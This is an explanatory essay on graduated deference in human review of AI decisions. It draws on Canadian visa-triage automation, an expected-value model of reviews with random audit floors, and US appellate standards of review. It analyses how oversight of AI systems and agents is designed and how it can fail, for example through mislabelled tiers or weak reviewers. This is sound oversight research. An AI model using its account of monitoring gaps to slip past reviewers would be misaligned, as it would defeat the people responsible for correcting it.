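# Graduated Deference in Human Review of AI Decisions

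## What a reviewer of AI decisions has to choose

Graduated deference is a way of dividing human attention among an AI system's decisions when there are too many for people to examine each one properly. The people in charge sort the decisions into classes beforehand and decide how closely reviewers will check each class. Reviewers accept some decisions unchecked, check others lightly, and work out their own answers for the rest. The main alternative is to check a random sample of all decisions at a single rate. Graduated deference works better than random sampling only if the sorting is roughly right and the reviewers are good at the cases they get, and neither is safe to assume.

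The problem is more pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps on their own. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action once agents run long chains of them, so human intervention should depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the dangers.

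Visa applications are a plainer case. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has run statistical models on visitor-visa applications since 2018, starting with online applications from China and India and expanding to the rest of the world in January 2022. According to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister, the models sort incoming files and automatically approve the applicant's eligibility in certain straightforward ones. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Complex files go straight to an officer for a full manual review, according to the Government of Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. A routine file also reaches an officer, who checks admissibility (whether something such as a security concern bars the applicant), makes the final decision, and may overturn the model's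 finding on eligibility.

So an officer who opens a routine file finds eligibility, one of the main questions, already decided. The officer can accept that finding, skim the file for anything odd, or decide eligibility again from the documents. Redoing a correct finding leaves less time for a complicated file further down the queue. For some other applications, the department lets the system give final approval without an officer. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists electronic travel authorizations for some applicants among these cases.

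Calling all of this AI is slightly awkward, because the briefing note lists predictive analytics for triage among the department's AI technologies but also states that the department does not use "intelligent automation". The label matters little for the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, covers both AI and rule-based systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

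### How many, how strictly, and when

Deference is the weight a reviewer gives to a decision because someone or something else has already made it. For example, an officer defers when they would have hesitated over a file but let the eligibility finding stand because the tool approved it. Graduated (or tiered) deference gives different classes of decision different levels of scrutiny, set in advance, while uniform spot-checking reviews a random sample of all decisions at one rate and by one standard. The levels are set in advance because if officers just look harder at whichever files feel wrong, they may do good work, but nobody can later tell which decisions got a serious look.

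People often describe oversight as having a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not distinguish between three separate choices. Two of these are how many decisions to review and what standard of review to apply, meaning how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer may overturn it. Under de novo review, the reviewer decides the question afresh, without deference. Under clear-error review, the reviewer overturns a finding only when firmly convinced that it is mistaken. Both terms come from appeals courts. An agency could review every decision under a standard so deferential that almost nothing changes, or review 2% of them de novo, and truthfully describe either as human review.

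The remaining choice is whether to review a decision before or after it takes effect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing past actions, intervening while an action is under way, and continuously monitoring the whole system. The reviewer's position in the process also limits what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and therefore cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out.

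When judging any of these arrangements, it is easy to confuse the reversal rate with the error rate. The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer overturns. The error rate is the share of all decisions, reviewed or not, that are wrong. A low reversal rate might mean that the AI is accurate, but it might equally mean that the reviewers looked at easy cases, applied a lenient standard or missed errors. Some reversals are false overrides, in which the reviewer replaces a correct decision with a wrong one.

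### What one review is worth

Suppose a reviewer is about to open one decision. The expected value of doing so is

p·d·s·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

where

- p is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong;
- d is the chance that the reviewer fixes it, if it is wrong;
- s is the share of the harm that a fix can still prevent;
- L is the loss if the error stands;
- f is the chance of a false override, if the AI's decision is right;
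- M is the loss from a false override;
- c is the cost of the review, including any delay it causes.

*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) quotes the legal economist Richard Posner's view that a procedural system should minimize the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of running the procedure. The formula applies this old idea to a single decision and also accounts for the possibility that a review itself produces a wrong decision.

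*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the most closely related published work, values a review by multiplying the chance that an answer is wrong by how fixable the error is and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of review. The result can be low but never negative, so the rule leaves out reviews that do more harm than good. The paper is still right that the most suspicious answer is often the wrong one to check first. A very suspicious answer may need someone to reconstruct what the question covered, while a moderately suspicious one may contain a wrong number that the reviewer can correct from the table the answer cites.

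They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough budget to review 144. Ranking by suspicion alone and ranking by review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence could repair about 43 of the errors selected by suspicion and about 102 of those selected by review value. Ranking by review value left more of the severe errors in place (67% of the severity-weighted total, against 55%), because severe errors in this test were mostly hard to repair. The researchers planted the errors and set the fixability scores by hand, and no human reviewed anything. The advantage disappeared when they raised their fixability assumptions far enough. The test shows that the ranking rule matters, but it is weak evidence of how much it would matter in an office.

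The type of error affects how often the AI goes wrong (p), how visible the mistake is to a reviewer (d), and how much harm it does (L). In the Park test, the evidence was enough to correct every planted numerical error but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. In the Canadian system, the tools may only approve and a person makes every refusal, so the designers evidently thought a wrong refusal was worse than a wrong approval, or at least harder to defend.

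Reversibility, s in the formula, is the share of the harm from a wrong decision that can still be undone when someone finds the error. If the review happens before the decision takes effect, s is 1, because no harm has happened yet. If it happens afterwards, s depends on the decision. An agency can still pay a benefit it wrongly withheld, though the claimant will have gone some months without it. If a database with no backup is deleted, s is 0, and even a perfect reviewer who looks at the decision the next morning prevents nothing. Moving a review from after the decision takes effect to before therefore gains p·d·(1 − s)·L, using the after-the-fact value of s, minus any harm from the delay. This gain is close to zero when the decision is easy to undo, which makes the delay a waste, but it is the whole value of the review when the decision is irreversible.

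This is why several otherwise different sources insist on prior review for irreversible actions. The EDPS calls the period before an output takes effect the critical window for intervention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request made after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". *AI Agents Under EU Law* asks for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. To limit the delay, it would pause only the steps that depend on the held action while the agent continues with the rest. It also cites a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures that they had no realistic way to prevent. That warning applies to a reviewer who sees irreversible decisions only after they take effect.

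Canada's government scores how reversible an automated decision is, but the score can miss the relevant error. Its departments fill in a questionnaire before automating a decision, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the answers for two purely rule-based tools that approve eligibility for work permits. The answer "reversible" added one point to their total of 52, which put them at a level where decisions may go out without direct human involvement (officers make the final decision anyway). The stated reason for that answer was that refused applicants can reapply within 90 days or go to the Federal Court. But these tools never refuse anyone. They can only err by approving someone wrongly, and the answer doesn't cover how easily the department could undo that.

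Comparative competence is how well the reviewer judges a given kind of question relative to the system under review. In the formula, d and f together represent it. If the stakes are equal on both sides (L = M), review happens before the decision takes effect, and review costs nothing, then reviewing does more good than harm only if d/f is larger than (1 − p)/p. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. The better the AI, the more careful its reviewer has to be to avoid doing net damage, because there are more correct decisions to spoil.

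The standard of review moves d and f in the same direction. A reviewer deciding de novo will generally fix more errors, but also commit more false overrides, than one who waits to be firmly convinced. Deference therefore makes sense when the reviewer is worse than the system at some kind of question. Hasday reports, for example, that human baseball umpires get about 8% of ball-and-strike calls wrong, and that everyone involved, including critics, accepts that the automated system is more accurate. Having umpires review the system's calls de novo would add errors. Major League Baseball tried a more sensible format in its minor leagues, in which the umpire makes the call and the system reviews it when a team objects.

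Most real work involves several questions, and the better judge may vary from one to the next. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Working alone, one of the language models recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. The researchers then split reviewing into ten aspects and found that human judgment would add most to the model's scores on three: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. Adding human judgments on only those three predicted a paper's average score about as well as adding them on all ten.

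An aspect was worth a person's time when the AI's scores failed to track the human ones and the difference mattered to the outcome. A large gap alone didn't justify review, since a model that scores every paper too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Choosing aspects by importance alone did significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 configurations. A language model extracted the "human judgments" from old reviews, so the study measures how much information those judgments carry, and no reviewer actually worked this way.

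### An invented example

In this made-up example, an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and its overseers can do 1,000 reviews. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the decisions reviewed, before they take effect, and never overturns a correct decision. Because c is the same for every review, it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Class of decision | Decisions | Wrong | Loss per error | Loss averted per review | Reviews, uniform | Reviews, tiered |
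|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 1% | 1 | 0.008 | 800 | 100 |
| Middling | 1,800 | 5% | 5 | 0.2 | 180 | 700 |
| Irreversible | 200 | 10% | 100 | 8 | 20 | 200 |

With no review, the errors would cause losses of 80 + 450 + 2,000 = 2,530 units. A uniform 10% check catches 80% of the errors in the tenth of cases it covers, so it prevents about 202 units of loss. The tiered plan prevents 1,600 on the irreversible cases, 140 on the intermediate ones and 0.8 on the routine ones. The total is about 1,741, more than eight times as much as the uniform check prevents with the same effort.

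Nearly all of the advantage comes from reviewing 200 irreversible decisions. In this example, one such review averts as much expected loss as 1,000 reviews of routine decisions, yet uniform checking uses 800 of its 1,000 reviews on routine ones. If the expected loss per decision were the same in every class, tiering would gain nothing. Timing matters just as much, because if the same reviewer saw the irreversible decisions only after they took effect, the 1,600 in averted loss would disappear and the tiered plan would avert about 141.

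Real rankings can concentrate harmful decisions near the top to a similar degree, at least on test data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions with the highest bias scores identified 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% identified 6%. Such a result depends entirely on the quality of the score.

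### Two ways to break it

Suppose the sorting mislabels all 200 irreversible cases as "routine". The overseers see an empty top tier and move its budget down, giving 900 reviews to the middling class and 100 to the routine one. The middling reviews avert 180. The other 100 reviews cover a random sample of the 8,200 cases labelled routine, including about 2.4 irreversible ones, and avert about 20. The total is about 200, against 202 for the uniform check. Tiering has lost its whole advantage, even though every reviewer is as good as before and the sorting is right for 98% of the cases.

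Suppose instead that the labels are right but the reviewer is bad at the irreversible cases, catching 14% of the errors and wrongly overturning 5% of the correct decisions. Each wrong outcome carries a loss of 100. The reviewer fixes 2.8 of the 20 wrong decisions, which prevents a loss of 280, and spoils 9 of the 180 correct ones, which adds a loss of 900. Reviewing the whole class therefore increases the total loss by 620 compared with leaving it alone. At a 10% error rate, the ratio of d to f must be above 9 for review to reduce losses, and here it is 2.8.

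Tiering makes this failure worse than uniform checking does. If the reviews of the other two classes go as before, the tiered plan loses about 479 units overall, while the uniform check, which sends only 20 irreversible cases to the same reviewer, loses about 20. Concentrating review on the gravest decisions magnifies the reviewer's effect on them, whether good or bad. The best plan with this reviewer would be to accept the irreversible decisions and use all 1,000 reviews on the middling class, which averts 200 units. That policy would be uncomfortable to defend in public, and finding a better reviewer would be a much better use of effort.

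The arithmetic also treats d as fixed however many cases the reviewer gets, but people catch fewer errors when they are tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect for approvals of agents' actions.

### Why some checks have to be random

Overseers could miss either failure for years. They know how many decisions they reviewed and how many they reversed, but they don't directly observe p, d or f, and they see nothing of the decisions that nobody opened. The remedy is a random floor, a minimum share of randomly chosen checks in every tier, including the most trusted. The 100 routine reviews in the tiered plan are such a floor. Moving them to the middling class would avert 19 more units, so the floor reduces what the plan achieves by about 1%.

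The floor helps overseers estimate error rates. The tiered plan would produce about 45 reversals in 1,000 reviews, or 4.5%, while the true error rate across all 10,000 decisions is 1.9%. Reviewers check more cases where errors are common, so the raw reversal rate overstates the overall error rate. If the cases within each tier are chosen at random, overseers can correct for this by weighting each tier's results by its size and then allowing for the errors reviewers miss. Without any checks in the routine tier, the estimate would leave out four-fifths of the decisions.

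*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which AI decisions to audit. An auditor checks every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, and spot-checks each of the rest with a small fixed probability. If that probability is one in twenty, each error found in a spot-check represents about twenty errors, so it raises the threshold sharply and the auditor then checks more decisions. Errors caught below the threshold gradually lower it again. The method keeps the share of AI errors that escape audit close to a chosen target, whatever the quality of the confidence scores.

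The guarantee depends on the spot-checks. The possible deviation from the target contains the term 1/γ, where γ is the spot-check probability, so halving the spot-checks doubles that term, and without spot-checks there is no guarantee. Purely random auditing can meet the same target, but it has to audit 90% of all decisions to miss no more than 10% of errors. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labeling, the selective methods needed far fewer audits. Gibbs and colleagues assume that every audit costs the same and that the auditor is always right, so their guarantee does not protect against a reviewer like the one who catches 14%.

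The floor is also useful for finding mislabelled cases. In the example with the wrong labels, 100 random checks in the routine tier have about a 92% chance of drawing at least one of the 200 irreversible decisions. This only helps if the reviewer checks the label as well as the decision, and if someone then asks how the case got there. Finding a mislabelled case is more informative when the decisions are made by an AI than when they are made by people. Tan and colleagues point out that AI errors are correlated across cases, whereas a person's slips are more idiosyncratic, so one bad case in a trusted tier is a reason to suspect more of the same kind. For this reason, they recommend full human review of a random fraction of cases. They also recommend getting the reviewer's own judgment before showing the AI's reasoning, which matters a lot for the floor because a reviewer who defers to the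 AI will tend to record a wrong decision as right.

Rare but serious concerns may need their own rule in addition to random checks. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the conference reviews that Tan and colleagues analyzed discussed ethics, so their selection method never sent that question to a human. They propose identifying such questions in advance and always having a person review them.

The people paying for the floor tend to see it as waste. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps one for tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the agency picks roughly 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling to measure non-compliance, separately from the audits it aims at returns likely to have unpaid tax. Critics complain that the random audits burden honest taxpayers and ignore known problem areas. By 2022 the number was already falling, and there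 was pressure to cut it further.

The size of the floor should depend on how low an error rate the overseers want to be able to claim when they find no errors. If n random checks turn up no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the error rate is p, the chance of n clean checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples above 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, with n counting only the people in that subgroup. In a tiered system, clean checks in one tier therefore don't limit how high the error rate could be in another.

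A small floor leaves a lot of uncertainty about the routine tier. After 100 clean checks, the upper bound on the error rate is still 3%, three times the true rate in the example. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean checks, three times the entire review budget. Mislabelled cases are also hard to rule out. If 100 random checks of the 8,200 "routine" cases find no irreversible ones, the tier could still contain as many as 246, more than the 200 that eliminated the advantage of tiering. A floor of 100 checks will probably reveal the mislabelling in the first batch. If it doesn't, the overseers need to keep sampling and combine the results of several batches before they can trust the tier.

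A run of clean checks is also weaker evidence when the reviewer misses more errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a report of zero events means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked. If a reviewer catches a share d of errors, the bound on the error rate after n clean checks becomes 3/(n·d). After 100 clean checks, that is 3.75% for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and about 21% for one who catches 14%.

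## How appeals courts decide how much to defer

US federal courts have long used graduated deference, and judges have written down their reasons for it. When someone loses before a trial judge or a federal agency and appeals, a panel of judges, usually three, reviews the decision. How strictly they review it depends mainly on the kind of question, and the appellant's brief must name the standard of review for each issue. Losing parties decide what to appeal, so the courts don't review any minimum share of decisions at random.

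### Four standards and one accident

Suppose a postal van hits a cyclist. The cyclist sues the United States, and a federal judge tries the case without a jury. The cyclist also applies for federal disability benefits, which the Social Security Administration denies. Both disputes reach the same appeals panel, which has four rulings to review.

| Ruling | Standard of review | The panel overturns it only if | What would be enough here |
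|---|---|---|---|
| State law gives nothing to a cyclist who was partly at fault | De novo | the panel reads the law differently | The panel's own reading of the state's cases |
| The cyclist rode through a red light | Clear error | the panel has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake | A traffic video in evidence shows a green light |
| The cyclist's expert missed the deadline and may not testify | Abuse of discretion | the judge got the law wrong, relied on a clearly mistaken fact, or made a choice outside the reasonable range | The judge miscounted the days and the expert was on time |
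| The cyclist can still do desk work | Substantial evidence | no reasonable person could accept the agency's evidence as adequate | The only medical report behind the finding describes another patient |

Suppose the panel reads both files and is about 60% sure that each of the four rulings is wrong. (Real judges don't attach percentages to their doubts.) The panel would overturn the ruling on state law and uphold the other three.

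There are fewer distinct levels of deference than the four names suggest. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) calls the difference between clear error and substantial evidence "subtle". *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (Newman, 2026) cites a 1990 case in which the Court called abuse of discretion "indistinguishable" from clear error. The largest difference is between de novo review and the other three standards, and whether judges actually behave differently under de novo review is a separate, empirical question.

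### Who is better placed to judge

The usual justification for these tiers is comparative competence. The U.S. Supreme Court set it out in *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), a case about a murder confession. New Jersey police questioned the suspect for 58 minutes. A detective presented himself as sympathetic and told the suspect, falsely, that the victim had just died and that police had found blood on his front steps. The suspect confessed and then fell into what the detective called a state of shock. Federal judges had to presume that the state courts' findings of fact were correct, so the Court had to decide whether "the confession was voluntary" was such a finding.

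The Court decided that it didn't. The presumption applied to the state courts' answer on whether the detective had used a particular tactic, because that was a question of fact. But federal judges had to decide independently whether a confession obtained that way was voluntary, which was a legal question. Justice O'Connor acknowledged that the label is "sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". Where the label is unclear and Congress hasn't settled the matter, judges sometimes ask which court is "better positioned" to decide. A trial judge who watched a witness testify, or watched a juror answer questions about possible bias, has seen something that the transcript leaves out. That advantage is much smaller for a confession, because the trial judge didn't see the important events in the police interview room either.

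A simple calculation puts rough numbers on "better positioned". Suppose a reviewer working only from the file puts the probability that a finding is wrong at q. The trial judge saw more than the file contains, and judges in that position make such a finding r times as often when it is true as when it is false. The odds that the finding is wrong are then q/(1 − q) divided by r. If wrongly overturning a finding is as bad as wrongly upholding one, the reviewer should overturn only when q is above r/(1 + r).

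If the judge saw nothing the panel cannot see, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which amounts to de novo review. If r is 3, the threshold is 75%, so a panel that is 60% sure of a mistake should leave the finding alone. When r is well above 1, then, clear-error review makes sense even for a panel that cares only about getting the answer right.

Nobody measures r for trial judges, and for the standard example it may be low. In experiments, people watching a stranger usually do only a little better than chance at telling lies from truth. A trial judge also hears the whole case, which probably helps more than watching faces. Still, *App Cts as 1st Responders* (2023), a law-review article, acknowledges some evidence that common beliefs about which decision-maker is superior "are not always accurate".

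Appeals courts are not supposed to defer to trial judges on questions of law. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1991, a nursing student had sued her college for making her withdraw after she failed to lose weight as agreed. Rhode Island's highest court had held that nearly complete performance of a contract can be enough, but it had applied that doctrine only to construction contracts. The trial judge had to predict whether it would also apply the doctrine to a college. He predicted that it would, partly because his 18½ years as a state judge had given him "a feel" for what that court would do. The jury awarded the student about $30,000. The appeals court deferred to the judge's prediction, as most appeals courts then did when trial judges ruled on the law of their own state.

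The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three and required de novo review. A trial judge works alone and quickly and spends most of the day on witnesses and evidence, while an appeals panel has a settled record, briefs that concentrate on the legal issue, and several judges who can argue with each other. The majority allowed that a trial judge might have real expertise, but expected it to show up in the written reasoning, where the panel could read it and be persuaded. It refused to let a panel rely on a judge's "inarticulable intuitions". Once the judge has written the reasons down, the panel has them too, so r in the threshold above falls towards 1.

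In de novo review, an appeals panel reads the earlier decision and then makes up its own mind. For AI decisions, Tan and colleagues advised collecting the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's reasoning, which is a stricter form of independence than appeals courts practise.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Buford v. United States* (2001) suggests that deference doesn't depend only on who watched the witnesses. Paula Buford had pleaded guilty to armed bank robbery, and her sentence depended on whether her earlier convictions were "related". Four were for gas-station robberies, which the government agreed to count as one. The fifth was for a drug crime. A state judge had sentenced her for all five at one hearing, but prosecutors had brought the drug case separately and she had pleaded guilty to it on a different day. If the drug conviction counted separately, she had the two prior convictions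 that expose a "career offender" to much harsher punishment. Nobody disputed these facts. The appeals court found the question close and wrote that the standard of review might decide it. It deferred and upheld the finding that the drug case was separate.

All nine justices agreed that the appeals court should defer. A trial judge sees many more consolidated cases than an appeals judge does, and knows what the procedures in nearby courts usually mean. A ruling on the details of Buford's hearings and docket numbers would also give other courts little guidance. If sentencing became inconsistent, the Sentencing Commission, which collects data nationwide, could rewrite the guideline. So an appeals court can have at least two reasons to defer besides the trial judge having seen the witness: the trial judge has handled more cases of the same kind, and a precedent would have little value.

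### Splitting one decision into parts

A single ruling often mixes questions that suit different judges. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Sandoz, Inc.* (2015) concerned a patent on a way of making a multiple sclerosis drug. The patent described the active ingredient as having "a molecular weight of 5 to 9 kilodaltons". Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the patent was invalid because this phrase was too vague: a mixture of molecules has several kinds of average weight. Justice Breyer's opinion gives the example of ten molecules, with four weighing 6 kilodaltons, three weighing 8 and three weighing 9. The most common weight is 6, the plain average is 7.5, and an average that counts heavier molecules more is, according to the opinion, "more than 8".

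The standard formula for a weight average actually gives about 7.7. The error doesn't affect the result, but it suggests why appeals judges might want to be careful about redoing technical findings.

Sandoz's best evidence was a graph in the patent. The legend listed one sample's molecular weight as 7.7, but the curve peaked at about 6.8, which seemed to rule out the "most common weight" reading. Teva's expert testified that converting the laboratory data into such a curve shifts the peak slightly, and Sandoz's expert disagreed. The trial judge believed Teva's expert and upheld the patent. The appeals court reviewed everything de novo, rejected that expert's explanation, and held the patent invalid.

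The Supreme Court sent the case back with instructions to separate the two questions. The appeals court had to accept the trial judge's finding about how a skilled chemist would understand the curve, which is a question of fact, unless that finding was clearly wrong. It then had to decide afresh what the patent means given that fact, because that is a question of law. The majority relied partly on an earlier opinion's view that redoing factual findings would divert a great deal of judicial effort while improving accuracy "only negligibly." It also thought that a judge who had sat through the whole proceeding would understand the science better than one reading selected pages.

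Sandoz objected that facts and law are hard to separate and that a single standard of review would be simpler. The majority answered that appeals courts separate them all the time. Justice Thomas raised a harder problem in dissent, arguing that a determination is more like law the more it defines rules that apply beyond the two parties. He put the determinations behind the reading of a patent on the law side. If two trial judges believe different experts about the same phrase, clear-error review could leave both readings in place. The majority expected this to happen only occasionally.

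Some questions can't be split cleanly into law and fact. After a judge has found the facts and identified the law, someone still has to decide whether the facts meet the legal test, such as whether a driver going a certain speed in the rain was careless. Lawyers call this a mixed question. Since 2018, the Supreme Court has chosen the standard of review for a mixed question based on whether answering it takes mostly legal or mostly factual work.

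In *Bufkin*, the Court applied this approach to veterans' disability benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance". Joshua Bufkin claimed that his Air Force service had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed it, two concluded that he didn't have it, and a fourth thought he did but allowed that others might disagree. The VA's appeals board found one of the negative reports especially persuasive, decided that the evidence was not in balance, and denied the claim. The justices held, seven to two, that the Veterans Court, which reviews the board, may overturn the board's judgment about balance only for clear error, because weighing doctors' reports against each other is mostly factual work.

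In the veterans' benefits system, deference increases as a case moves up. The board decides a veteran's claim de novo after the regional office denies it. The Veterans Court defers to the board on facts but not on law, and the next court up can't review most factual questions. For most veterans, the Veterans Court is the last chance at judicial review.

This deference also works against the rule it is meant to protect, the benefit-of-the-doubt rule, which gives close cases to the veteran. Whether a case is close is often itself a close question, and on appeal clear-error review resolves it in the VA's favor. Justice Jackson, in a dissent that Justice Gorsuch joined, pointed out that Congress had amended the statute in 2002 after complaints that the Veterans Court was rubber-stamping these decisions. The majority replied that Congress would have named a new standard if it had wanted one.

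Newman, a federal appeals judge for decades, doubts that "mostly legal or mostly factual" explains the results. Applying a legal test to facts always looks like legal work to him. He suspects that, at least in some cases, judges review de novo where they want to produce a clear rule. For example, appeals courts decide for themselves what counts as probable cause for a search because police need to know in advance, but they leave carelessness to the trial court because nobody expects a precise rule for careful driving. He offers this as a pattern worth studying, based on only some initial research. If he's right, a de novo review is partly meant to guide later cases, and calculating its value from the case at hand alone would miss that benefit.

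The Court extended deference further in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided unanimously in March 2026. An asylum seeker had testified that a hitman was targeting him in El Salvador. According to Constitutional Law Reporter, the immigration judge believed him but ruled that what he described did not amount to persecution. Six appeals courts had been deciding such questions de novo and five had been deferring, as Valdez (2026) recounts in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*. The justices chose deference, even when the facts are undisputed. The agency's ruling stands unless the evidence would force every reasonable decision-maker to the opposite conclusion, according to the law firm Quarles in *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations*.

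The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) criticizes the ruling and describes it as foreshadowing three later decisions that gave the executive "extraordinary deference" on immigration enforcement. The stakes had strikingly little effect on the standard, which matters for the design of tiers. A wrong refusal could send someone back to a hitman, yet the standard is among the most deferential that appeals courts use. US courts review constitutional questions more closely, but otherwise they mostly deal with the gravity and permanence of harm in other parts of the process.

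### Errors that matter and errors that don't

A panel that finds a mistake doesn't always change the outcome. If the trial judge wrote the wrong date for the cyclist's accident and the date didn't affect the decision, the error is harmless and the judgment stands. *Bufkin* notes that the Veterans Court has to apply the same harmless-error rule as ordinary civil courts, where the party complaining of an error usually has to show that it caused harm. When a criminal trial violates the defendant's constitutional rights, the burden generally shifts to prosecutors, who must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation didn't affect the verdict.

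Plain-error review covers mistakes that nobody objected to at the time. In federal criminal cases, the defendant has to show that the error was obvious and affected substantial rights, which usually means it probably changed the result. Even then, the appeals court normally corrects the error only if leaving it would seriously damage the fairness or reputation of the courts. The rule is harsh on defendants with inattentive lawyers. It exists because an objection during the trial lets the judge fix the problem right away, whereas an appeal might require a second trial.

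Appeals courts reverse convictions for a few errors, called structural errors, without asking whether they affected the outcome. Examples include a judge having a financial stake in a conviction and a court wrongly refusing the defendant a lawyer. Such an error affects everything in the record, so an appeals court can't work out how the trial would have gone with an impartial judge or a competent defence. The court reverses the conviction even if the evidence of guilt is strong.

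### Harm that a later appeal can't undo

A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished with a case, and the winner can often enforce the judgment while the appeal is pending. When waiting for the appeal would do permanent damage, a court can order a stay, which suspends the decision until the appeal is over. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court said judges should weigh how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect other parties, and the public interest.

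These considerations correspond fairly well to the gain from moving a review forward, which is p·d·(1 − s)·L minus the harm from delay. Likely success corresponds to p·d, irreparable harm corresponds to (1 − s)·L, and the other two considerations include the harm from delay. But judges don't simply multiply the chance of success by the harm, because they require more than a slim chance of winning, however terrible the harm would be. A small probability of a disaster may therefore not be enough for a stay.

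*Nken* also shows how a court can misjudge reversibility. The justices reasoned that deportation is not irreparable in itself because people who later win their appeals can come back, and they relied on the government's account of how it helped them return. In 2012 government lawyers told the Court that this account had overstated the help officials were giving. As with the Canadian work-permit questionnaire, the Court had assumed that a remedy available in principle worked in practice.

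Courts can also hear some appeals before a case ends. The collateral-order rule allows this when a ruling finally settles an important issue separate from the main dispute and will be effectively unreviewable later. The usual example is an official who claims immunity from being tried at all, since winning after the trial is too late. The rule is narrow. In *Coopers & Lybrand v. Livesay* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused an early appeal to investors whom the trial judge had barred from suing as a class. Their claims were too small to be worth pursuing individually, so the ruling was likely to end the case in practice (lawyers called this the "death knell"). The Court refused because the investors could still, in principle, continue individually and appeal at the end. Twenty years later, a new procedural rule gave appeals courts discretion to hear such appeals early.

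Appeals courts defer completely to acquittals. The Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offence, so prosecutors can't appeal a jury's not-guilty verdict, even one based on an obvious mistake. Convicted defendants can appeal, and if they argue that the evidence was too weak, judges ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. The law treats a wrongful conviction as so much worse than a wrongful acquittal that it doesn't correct wrongful acquittals at all. Reversal rates in criminal appeals therefore don't measure how often juries wrongly acquit.

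### What carries over to AI

The argument about time also applies to human review of AI decisions. Redoing every factual finding would take a caseworker as much time as it would take an appeals judge, and would probably bring as little benefit when the findings are already good.

The argument that trial judges deserve deference because they have better information applies to AI only sometimes. An AI that decides a benefits claim from the same documents as its reviewer has no advantage comparable to a trial judge's from watching a witness testify. But when a coding agent runs a program and it fails, the agent has information that a reviewer reading its summary lacks. The argument from experience also applies only sometimes. An AI may handle more cases in a week than a trial judge does in a career, but the judges in *Buford* earned deference because they knew what local procedures meant. An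 AI may learn nothing from the extra cases if nobody tells it which of its decisions turned out wrong.

The case for deciding questions of law de novo is stronger for AI than for trial judges. A judge who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong, but a widely used model can repeat the same error in every file. Under the approach in *Teva*, an agency reviewer would defer to the AI on, say, the income figure it took from a payslip, but would decide afresh what the regulation counts as income. An appeals court's answer to a legal question binds the trial judges below it, whereas a caseworker who overturns an AI decision corrects only one file, and the error continues in others until someone changes the system.

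The courts' reasoning also depends on things that a trial judge supplies and an AI may not. After a trial without a jury, federal judges must state their findings of fact and conclusions of law separately, and the appeals panel can check them against a fixed record. A language model can also write reasons, usually fluently, but they may have played little part in producing its decision. Judges rationalize too, but they have to sign their reasons. The losing party's lawyers also search the record for mistakes and present the strongest ones to the panel. Most reviewers of AI decisions have no such help, so a standard that works in court could let far more errors through when they apply it.

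Bias also weakens the case for deference. *Miller* mentions that appeals judges have occasionally reviewed findings independently because they suspected the fact-finder of bias. Reviewers have a similar reason to suspect an AI set up by a company that saves money on every refusal. Some other failures should be treated as courts treat structural error. If an AI decided a claim using another person's records, the reviewer should start again, even if the answer looks right.

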